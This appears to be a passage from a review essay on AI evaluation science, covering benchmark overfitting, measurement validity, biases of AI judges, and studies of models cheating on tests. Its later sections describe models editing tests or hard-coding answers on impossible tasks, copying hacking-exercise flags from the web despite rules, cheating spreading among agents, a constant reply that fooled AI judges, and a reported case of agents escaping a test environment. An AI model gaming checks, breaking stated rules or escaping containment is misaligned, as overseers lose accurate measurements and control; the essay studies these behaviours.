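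Suppose a team has 100 days to improve a model. It can spend them on a benchmark or on work no benchmark measures, such as getting the model to flag customer requests that make no sense. Each day on the benchmark earns a reward of b. The team takes pride in its work, so it values the t-th day of unmeasured work at 100/t. It will do unmeasured work until 100/t falls to b, which happens after 100/b days. At b = 2, the team spends 50 days on each. At b = 5, it spends only 20 days on unmeasured work and 80 on the benchmark. The team hasn't cheated in either case, and the benchmark score reflects better performance on the benchmark.

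Thomas and Uminsky recommend using many measures at once because they are harder to game together. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. Adding measures helps only with qualities that somebody has found a way to assess. The effect of rewarding only measured tasks also depends on whether they compete with the unmeasured ones. If better training improves a model at everything, rewarding the measured tasks improves the rest too.

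### From a concept to a number

Some scores are poor measures before anyone optimizes them, because their designers simplified too much. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from a vague idea to a test. They propose four levels of measurement, adapted from political science. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that ties the word to observable things. Measurement instruments, such as grader instructions and scoring rules, put that definition into practice. Measurements are the resulting numbers.

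Their main example is measuring how much of a model's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every kind of insult. To systematize it, researchers might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and list patterns of language, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. A reply's score is the number of times these patterns occur. The researchers then decide who will count the patterns, write instructions with examples and test them before scoring a sample of replies.

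Mistakes can enter at any level, and different people are likely to notice them. A colleague might point out that the list of patterns omits common slurs. People with disabilities might object that it also omits calling them "inspirational", which many others hear as praise. A programmer might find a bug that drops one pattern from the total, as Wallach and colleagues say happened in their own work. Checking an AI judge against human graders would catch at most the bug, because both would use the same incomplete list.

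Mathematics benchmarks have a similar problem. MATH, a set of competition problems, is meant to test problem-solving, while FrontierMath is about AI's potential contribution to research, yet people cite both as evidence of "mathematical reasoning". Some models also score higher on such tests when particular numbers appear more often in their training data, which should be irrelevant. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence that could expose such faults. Two of these are whether a score agrees with other trusted measures of the same thing and whether it differs from measures of something else. For example, a count of demeaning text shouldn't simply rise and fall with hostility.

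They also address the objection that current tests "kind of work" and everyone uses them, arguing that this isn't good enough now that so many people rely on these systems. This argument is more convincing for concepts like fairness or harm than for narrow ones like whether a program runs. They support their case with examples rather than a trial showing that tests built this way predict real behavior better.

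### Rare failures disappear in an average

Averaging is the most common simplification. Suppose models A and B each answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A scores 90 points on every answer. Model B scores 91 on 999 answers and zero on the last, where it tells a patient to take a lethal dose. Model B still ranks higher because its average is 90.9.

A test is often too small to include a rare lethal answer. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a test of 100 prompts shows no failures about 90% of the time, but a service handling a million requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate compatible with a test that shows no failures, at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n. A clean run of 100 prompts therefore rules out only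 failure rates above about 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean prompts.

This strengthens the case for automated evaluation, but the calculation holds only if the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. If 0.1% of replies are real failures, a grader that wrongly flags 1% of good replies would also produce about ten false alarms for every real failure, so a person still has to read whatever it flags. The prompts must also resemble real use, and testing 3,000 polite questions provides little evidence of what happens when someone is trying to cause harm.

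### Why benchmarks worked anyway

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, points out that they drove a decade of real progress in image recognition, although the theories above suggest they should have failed long ago. Statisticians advise keeping a test set locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on them for years. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best existing score as the main justification for any new method in the field. Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, which he calls "the mistake that made machine learning", and asks why they still led to progress.

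Part of the answer is that a large test set can withstand a lot of use. If competitors settle on all k submissions in advance, then with 95% probability every score on a test of n questions will be within

√(ln(40k) / 2n)

of the truth. With 10,000 questions, that is 1.4 points for a single submission and only 3.0 points for a million.

The guarantee fails once competitors use each score to design their next submission, as they do in practice. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that limits how much competitors can learn this way. The organizer chooses a step, say one point. When a submission beats the competitor's previous best by more than one step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With one-point steps, a competitor's displayed score can rise at most about 100 times, so competitors learn little about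 the hidden answers from it.

On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. With the Ladder, it grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number, and the same change raises it by only about a quarter. Blum and Hardt also tested the method on submissions to a real contest on the competition website Kaggle. The Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's own, partly because there had been little overfitting, apparently much less than the theory allows.

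The Ladder assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. The method also can't help if the answers have leaked.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues looked for the damage directly in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Researchers had competed for almost ten years on ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs. The team built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible, including the photo sources and labeling instructions, and then ran dozens of old and new models on them.

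Accuracy on the new photographs was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the order of the models hardly changed, and models with higher original scores tended to lose less. Each point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on CIFAR-10 to 1.7. If years of competition had fitted models to the quirks of the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest ones, accuracy returned almost exactly to the original scores.

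Other researchers went further and built a dataset meant to differ from ImageNet as much as possible. *ImageNot* (2024) reports that the main image models of the period, trained from scratch on this noisy data, still ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are useful for their rankings, not their scores.

Rankings can also stay correct when the grader makes mistakes. If a grader gets each verdict wrong with probability e, regardless of which model wrote the answer, a model with true accuracy a will score e + a(1 − 2e) on average. With a 10% error rate, models with true accuracies of 80% and 90% would score 74% and 82%, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. For this reason, the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which summarizes work by Hardt's group, recommends spending a limited budget on one unreliable label for each of many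 questions rather than several labels for each of a few. That supports cheap automated grading, as long as the goal is to rank models and the errors don't favor any of them.

### Why language models are harder to rank

Hardt doesn't think the good record of image benchmarks carries over automatically to language models. In October 2026, when his book on benchmarks was new, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summarized his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". In the image contests, everyone trained on the same data. Language models learn from different, often secret, collections of text, so one model may have seen more questions like those on the test than another. Hardt compares this to choosing between a better student and a worse one who crammed for the exam.

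His remedy is to give every model the same training for a benchmark before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 open models on 24 benchmarks before and after such training. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed, on average, on the order of 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it. Even the two mathematics benchmarks agreed only moderately before the training, with a τ of 0.55, which rose to 0.84.

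The result supports Hardt's view that the benchmarks were measuring something real beneath the differences in preparation. But the models had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. Zhang and colleagues also agree that ordinary testing is still useful for measuring how a model performs without extra training, which matters to customers who use it as it comes.

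Combining many benchmarks into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt compares to the paradoxes of voting. Adding weak models can change which model leads. Suppose a leaderboard ranks two models by their average position on three tasks, and model A leads because it beats model B on the first two. Two weak models then join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's positions are now 1, 1 and 4, while B's are still 2, 2 and 1, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

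Hardt is also doubtful about using models to grade other models. AI judges tend to favor their own output, which violates the assumption that grading errors affect all models equally, and statistical corrections help only modestly when the judge is no better than the model it grades. Making benchmarks harder as models improve isn't a complete solution either, because his group proved that progress can still stall after a few rounds.

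### When a ranking is enough

Someone choosing between two models needs to know only which is better, and the image studies are good evidence that a heavily used benchmark can still show this. OpenAI's safety rules compare a score with a threshold, so the score itself has to be accurate. A ranking would not be enough, because all the models compared might be safe, or even the safest might fail once in a thousand requests. On ImageNet, scores were off by more than ten points even though nobody seems to have gamed the test.

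Even the ranking of models is reliable only if the models had similar preparation and the grader treats them alike. Outsiders can give open models the same preparation, but they need the developer's permission to do this with a closed model. The incentives matter less if good qualities tend to improve together. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores once every model had been prepared. Rewarding the measured parts of general ability therefore probably improves much of the rest. Their benchmarks covered subjects like science, medicine and common sense, so the result doesn't show that the same is true of honesty or rare dangerous behavior.

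Recht and colleagues' method can help settle particular cases. If an evaluator writes a new test by the same procedure and the newest models lose the most points, the old scores were probably due in part to gaming or contamination. If all the models lose about the same, the new questions are probably just harder. Copying a procedure faithfully is difficult, though, as Recht and colleagues found even with photographs and detailed records. A faithful copy also has the same gaps as the original, so a second test of demeaning language built from the same list of patterns would miss "inspirational" again.

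## Experiments on AI judges

### Agreement with people

An AI judge's ranking is useful only if its verdicts resemble those of competent people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel post about Hawaii, and the follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The people cast about 3,000 votes.

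Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader 85% of the time, while two human graders agreed with each other 81% of the time. When graders who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its verdict, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. GPT-4 was also much cheaper than human grading.

The 85% figure excludes ties. Leaving them out removed more than a third of the votes, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With those votes included, GPT-4's agreement with people fell to 66%, while people agreed with one another 63% of the time and guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 predicted one person's vote about as well as another person did, but neither did so very well. GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. When it solved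 each problem first and was shown its solution while grading, it accepted wrong answers in only 3 of 20.

Judges do better on simpler questions. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 general models as judges on 534 items, with questions such as whether a reply encouraged harm, revealed personal information or could damage a brand. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of flagged replies that were bad with the share of bad replies that the judge caught. The best judge, GPT-4o, reached 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks. That seems fair for checks like these, though one person labeled all the items and only 34 involved jailbreaks.

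*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), a review of automated measures, reports that AI judges often match human ratings better than older measures such as BLEU, but that the agreement is still inconsistent. It also finds that, for automated measures in general, agreement with human ratings depends on the task, the dataset and the quality of the systems under test, so a good result on one task may not carry over to another.

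### Changing one thing at a time

To find out why a judge goes wrong, which agreement rates don't show, experimenters change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and count how often the verdict changes. They might swap the order of two answers, pad one with sentences that add no information, or rewrite it in a different tone. Some verdicts would change by chance, so careful experimenters also send the original prompt twice to measure how often that happens.

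*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares how often AI judges change their verdicts when the prompt is altered and when the same prompt is repeated. It covers two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-4o, for example, changed its verdict on 26% of pairs of answers when their order was swapped, but on only about 5% when it received the same prompt again. The difference of about 21 percentage points is the effect of the order. The table gives this difference for several changes to the prompt.

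| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Pad the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Pad the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Rewrite either answer in an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Add an invented citation to the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Add an invented citation to the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
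| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |

Swapping the answers gives the clearest evidence of bias, because the order can't make an answer better. Current judges have improved a great deal on this test, but they still have trouble when the answers are similar in quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, which used summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. Each summary was about a tenth as long as the article. The four judges had to pick a winner, and swapping the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts. They usually favored whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can't detect a difference in quality. Their judges were also older or smaller than those of Lukassen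 and colleagues, which probably explains part of the difference between the two studies' results.

Position bias also varies between judges released around the same time. On another set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong preference for the second position in Claude Haiku 4.5. Evaluators can guard against position bias by running each comparison twice, once in each order, and counting contradictory results as a tie, as the MT-Bench researchers did. In the Guardian experiment, letting judges declare a tie and having them consider each criterion separately cut contradictions by 44% to 65%.

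Switching to a cheaper judge can bring order bias back. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. A typical one costs about 1/37 as much as a 2026 judge that explains its verdict. All eight showed order bias, which changed 8 to 24 verdicts per 100 beyond chance.

### Length and tone

Results on length seem to conflict. When Zarei and colleagues compared summaries without a length limit, the longer one won 74% of decided comparisons, although it was only about 14 words longer on average. With a limit, it won 57%. But padding the worse answer hardly helped it with any judge in the table except GPT-3.5 Turbo, and padding the better answer often led current judges to reject it.

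The results probably differ because the extra sentences in the table added nothing, while those in the first drafts of the summaries may have added facts, which could justify some of the preference for length. Some early judges couldn't tell padding from added information. When Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of it, GPT-3.5 preferred the longer version 91% of the time and GPT-4 only 9% of the time. Empty padding is therefore a poor way to get a better rating from a current judge, but a developer might still gain from training a model to say more.

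An emotional tone had the largest effect on most of the 2026 judges. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful reduced the share of verdicts in its favor by 55 to 77 percentage points. One angry answer to a simple price calculation begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Many people would also mark that answer down. The original answers in this test differed only in clarity and coherence, and the rewriting may have damaged both. Judges might also have good reason to distrust an invented citation, especially an implausible one. These results show that presentation affects the judges' verdicts, but measuring how often it leads them to the wrong verdict would require human verdicts on the same rewritten answers.

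### Models grading their own answers

A judge that prefers its own answers may simply be right, if its answers are the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got around this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US doctors had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written which. For each answer, the researchers calculated

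self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means the model placed its own answer higher than the other models did. The average was 1.22 places, out of a possible seven. All eight models favored their own answers, by margins from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other models ranked the same answers at about 4.7.

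Simple win rates would have been a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first, and its self-preference was only about one place. The Qwen models seldom ranked their own answers near the top, but they still placed these weak answers higher than the other judges did.

Hiding the models' names does little to reduce self-preference. On the 200 questions that Ansari and colleagues tested both ways, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them visible. Removing the list of grading criteria didn't help either. The models seem to respond to something in the answers themselves, perhaps a familiar style or way of reasoning. Shared mistakes could also produce self-preference, since a model that has learned something false about a drug may include it in an answer and then mark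 that answer correct. The comparison with physicians' rankings is unfinished, so it's also possible that a model is sometimes right about its own answer and the other seven models are wrong.

Other experiments have found smaller or inconsistent effects. Zarei and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-OSS-120b favored its own summaries. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusted for answer quality and found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the opposite in the small model Llama 3 8B. Claude and GPT judges also tended to score other models from their own family higher. The self-preference was about as large as a 0.02 difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so it matters only when two models have nearly equal scores. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges were slightly more lenient toward models from their own family, but correcting for this hardly changed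 the models' ranking.

Self-preference is therefore most dangerous when a single judge decides between close competitors and one of them comes from the judge's own model family. Choosing a judge from another company avoids the most obvious conflict but may not be enough, because earlier work described in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favor models that behave like them.

### A constant reply that beat real models

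The biases above can raise a score without anyone intending it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested how far someone could raise a score on purpose. They used a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always gives the same reply. That reply was useless as an answer to any question, so a human grader would never have preferred it to a real answer.

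AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark at the time, has 805 instructions and uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each answer with a reference answer. The null model won 86.5% of the comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length, while the best real model with a verified score had won 57.5%. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the null model scored 83.0, just above the best verified score of 82.6. On MT-Bench, it scored 9.55 out of 10, and the best verified score was 8.96. Cruder constant replies, which contained only self-praise, won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

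Keeping the test's instructions secret would not have stopped the researchers, because they prepared the reply without using them. AlpacaEval's correction for length, introduced so that models couldn't win by writing more, raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because its reply was short.

The researchers called for better defenses against cheating. A rule that rejects identical replies to different questions would catch this null model, and so would a person who read two of its replies. But the researchers warned that a determined cheater could produce something harder to notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a later study that tried 15 kinds of attack on judges. Some of the attacks got judges to pass every harmful reply as safe, and defenses such as having several judges vote helped only partly.

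The null model proves that a model can top a leaderboard without answering a single question. The judge's high agreement with people on honest answers had not revealed this weakness. The demonstration used one old judge, and it doesn't prove that any developer has cheated this way or that a current judge would give the same reply a high score.

### Judges that score attacks on safety training

To test a model's safety training, researchers attack it with prompts meant to extract harmful help and count how often they succeed. Some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts for one request, too many for people to read, so AI judges usually do the counting. *A Coin Flip for Safety* checked such judges against people. It used five kinds of attack on four open models, with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. One judge picked out the replies that seemed harmful, and people then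 rated 6,642 of these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

The human raters judged only 1,437 of the flagged replies, or 22%, to be harmful. The researchers then gave four other judges, all models specialized in safety, a sample of 2,746 replies that was half harmful and half harmless. They report the judges' average accuracy as 53% in one place in the study and 57% in another, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

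Developers usually check a safety judge on ordinary examples of harmful and harmless text. The text it judges during an attack can differ from those examples in three ways. First, some attacks make a model produce garbled text. Second, each model under attack has its own way of writing. Even on replies to plain requests, without any attack, HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45% of those from one Llama model and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Third, some content is harder to judge. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognize than explicit violence. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%, but a test limited to those requests covers less of what could go wrong.

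False alarms build up when an attack makes many attempts, because a single flagged reply makes the whole attack count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm over 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the model never gives harmful help. In one of the study's comparisons, an attack that relies on many attempts looked like the most successful, but came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

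The comparison with a coin flip is harsher than the evidence supports. People rated only replies that one judge had flagged, so the sample left out the many plain refusals, which are easy to classify. A second judge with the same standards as the first would flag nearly everything in the balanced sample and be right half the time. The four judges were also older specialized models. Biskupski and Kleber found that such models did worse on average than a general model of similar size, and that one family was close to guessing. A current general model might do much better. But the flagged replies are the ones that matter for counting successful attacks, and most of them were false alarms.

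These errors made the models look less safe than they were. The opposite error, passing a dangerous reply as harmless, is worse for a company deciding whether to release a model. The study couldn't measure it, because nobody rated the replies that the first judge had passed.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several judges and taking a majority vote seems like an easy improvement. If three judges are each wrong about 10% of cases, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only 2.8%. But if they are always wrong about the same cases, the majority is still wrong about 10%. When a test averages the scores of n equally accurate judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ, random error in the average is as large as with

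n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

The safety judges' errors were far from independent. Three of the judges had overall accuracies between 51% and 59%, but were right only 17% to 30% of the time on replies that all the other judges had got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy on those replies would have been about the same as their overall accuracy. For some of the harmful requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human raters.

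The same things also tend to sway current judges. In the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, the particular prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether an emotional tone changed a verdict, and the choice of judge mattered little. They also cite a study of grading with rubrics in which larger models repeated a cheap judge's most confident errors about 96% of the time. Some of this agreement may be legitimate, if the rewritten answers were worse or the reference labels were wrong. Even so, a second AI judge often adds little information about whether the first was right.

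Panels reduce the effect of biases that only one judge has. In a panel of eight, if one judge moves its own model up by 1.22 places, the model's average rank changes by only about 0.15. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels from different model families for this reason. But a panel can't correct an error that all its judges share, such as a preference for confident but incomplete medical advice. Having a model check its own verdict is no substitute for a panel. When Biskupski and Kleber tried this with six models, it made the results worse in nearly every case.

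### Why close cases decide

A judge can agree with people most of the time and still be unreliable on the comparisons that matter. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the two were closely matched. A company choosing between a new model and its predecessor is usually comparing closely matched models. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 97% of 900 easy comparisons and 60% of 100 close ones. Its overall agreement is 93%, but if the company's decision depends on the close comparisons, the relevant figure is 60%.

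On *JudgeBench* (2024), a collection of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, GPT-4o with a standard set of judging instructions picked the correct answer only 57% of the time. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs from the same collection, showing them each pair in both orders. When a judge gave the same verdict both times, it was right 60% to 69% of the time. When swapping the answers changed its verdict, its first verdict was right only 47% to 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A verdict that changes with the order is therefore a good reason to involve a person, although a consistent verdict can still be wrong.

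The same applies to safety decisions. Most replies to harmful requests may be obvious refusals, and a judge that classifies these correctly will agree with people on nearly every reply. But the decision to release the model may depend on a few replies that start with a warning and then give partial help. A company that validates its judge on a random sample will see hardly any of these, so it needs to check the judge separately on cases near its threshold.

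No one knows how often judge errors change real decisions. The experiments used difficult pairs or added features that ordinary answers may rarely contain, so their error rates don't apply directly to a company's tests. Many errors also have no consequences. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one judge changed about 3% of its verdicts when given identical prompts again, but the same competitor won all ten repetitions of the contest. The competitors were a standard model and a lighter version of it, so the result might have been less stable for an evenly matched pair. To count the decisions that judge errors change, someone would have to take real release decisions, have people regrade the cases near the threshold, and ask the company whether the new score would have changed its decision.

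## Experiments and test logs on models that cheat

Researchers built the null model to fool an AI judge, but ordinary language models also find ways to pass tests without doing the work, often when nobody has suggested it. Researchers can't detect this from the score, because a fooled grader records the same pass as for an honest solution. Some have therefore designed tests in which cheating leaves a clear trace, while others have searched transcripts of ordinary tests for signs of cheating.

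### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested eight models on altered versions of two programming benchmarks: LiveCodeBench, a set of short puzzles, and SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to large, real programs. An AI model changed the software tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while one of its tests requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that obeyed would fail the altered tests, so every pass was cheating.

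Cheating was common on the large programs. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in which one test had a wrong expected answer. It also passed 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other, which rules out the charitable reading that the tests were right and the instructions out of date. It passed only 2.9% of the short puzzles with one wrong expected answer. The models had more tools on the large programs, so task size may not explain the whole difference.

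Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

Small changes to the instructions or test setup could greatly change how often models cheated. With looser instructions, GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the contradictory puzzles, compared with 1% under the strict instructions. Strict wording helped much less on the large programs, where it lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model hand a faulty task to a person worked better, cutting the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. At least for OpenAI's models, much of the cheating seems to have happened because the test setup kept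 prompting them to try again and offered no way to give up. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

This test identifies cheating more cleanly than most, but it only measures what models do when they can't succeed honestly. A model that can solve a task has less reason to cheat, so nobody can infer from the 76% how many passes on the ordinary SWE-bench are false.

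Later benchmarks use solvable tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) includes planted shortcuts, and software can detect when a model uses one, but this method can't catch other shortcuts. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), named after the usual technical term for this kind of cheating, includes more natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The 13 models tested cheated at rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero), far below GPT-5's rates on the impossible repairs.

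### Looking up the answer

In each Cybench exercise, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text called a flag. The exercises come from public hacking contests, so people have posted solutions online. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models a web search tool and ran each model on 23 of these exercises, once under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline instructions didn't mention cheating. The standard ones told the model to solve the exercise legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe ones listed forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

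An AI judge read all 1,518 transcripts, and a program then searched them for suspicious commands. The judge reconsidered the cases that only the program had flagged, and a person decided those that remained unresolved. The researchers added the program because the judge had missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. They excluded 23 transcripts in which Grok 4.20 mostly gave up at once, which left 1,495.

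| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Runs that passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Under the baseline instructions, the only model that didn't cheat was DeepSeek-R1-0528, which didn't pass any exercises either.

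Whether the baseline behavior counts as cheating is debatable. The researchers had given the models a search tool and hadn't told them not to look for solutions, and a programmer who looked up a known solution at work would be doing nothing wrong. Either way, a score earned by copying flags from a website is no evidence that the model can break into a system. The rates under the standard and severe instructions are better evidence of rule-breaking. In seven cases under the severe instructions, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning before breaking it.

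The study's claim that cheating inflated some scores as much as fivefold is misleading, though. Under the baseline instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 exercises, only 8 of them without cheating. Under the standard instructions it passed 20, all without cheating, so it had apparently been looking up answers it could have worked out. GPT-5.4, the source of the fivefold figure, went from 2 passes without cheating to 9. Across all the models, the pass rate was 41.5% under the baseline instructions, including passes that involved cheating, and 36.0% under the standard instructions, excluding them. Cheating therefore probably inflated the average score by closer to 6 percentage points than the 15 that Kouremetis and colleagues attribute to it.

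Counting only clean passes can also distort a ranking. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both passed 19 exercises under the baseline instructions, but GPT-5.5 had 15 clean passes and Opus had 8. Under the standard instructions, Opus had 20 and GPT-5.5 had 17. The researchers estimate that differences of up to four exercises could be chance, so the two models may well be equally skilled. If so, the large gap in clean passes reflected how readily each model searched for solutions. Discarding cheated passes afterward is a poor substitute for telling models not to cheat.

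Stricter instructions also changed how models cheated. The number of runs in which a model searched online for solutions fell from 161 under the baseline instructions to 25 under the severe ones. The number in which a model looked for the answer in the test's own files and systems rose from 15 to 20, and seven models began doing this that hadn't before, though these last numbers are small. A blog post of the same title by Kouremetis (2026) says the stricter instructions made four models cheat more, but the full study treats the increases as indistinguishable from noise.

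Anthropic called Cybench saturated after Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of it. Kouremetis and colleagues object that the company didn't report checking those results for cheating, but their own data suggest that its conclusion was roughly right. Under the severe instructions, Opus 4.6 solved 17 of the 23 exercises without cheating, with one attempt at each, whereas Anthropic had allowed it 30 attempts.

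### Agents that see each other cheat

These experiments tested each model alone, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The 17 preregistered experiments used six models and 20,111 agents. When the record was empty and the instructions said that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated, compared with 94% after they saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

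Catching a cheat only partly prevented further cheating, and 34% of agents still cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected one. Cheating also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

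The promise to accept anything that passed may have encouraged the first cheats, so the 33% figure is hard to apply elsewhere. The comparisons are stronger evidence, because Vaid changed what the agents saw and measured the difference. They also suggest a statistical problem for tests of agent teams. Under the formula for correlated judges, 100 agents whose results have a correlation of only 0.1 provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Faisal (2026) recounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

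### Rates in ordinary test logs

Testing organizations also keep transcripts of tests they ran for other reasons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman divide what the tool found into cases where the model obtained the solution during the test and cases where it exploited a gap in the grader.

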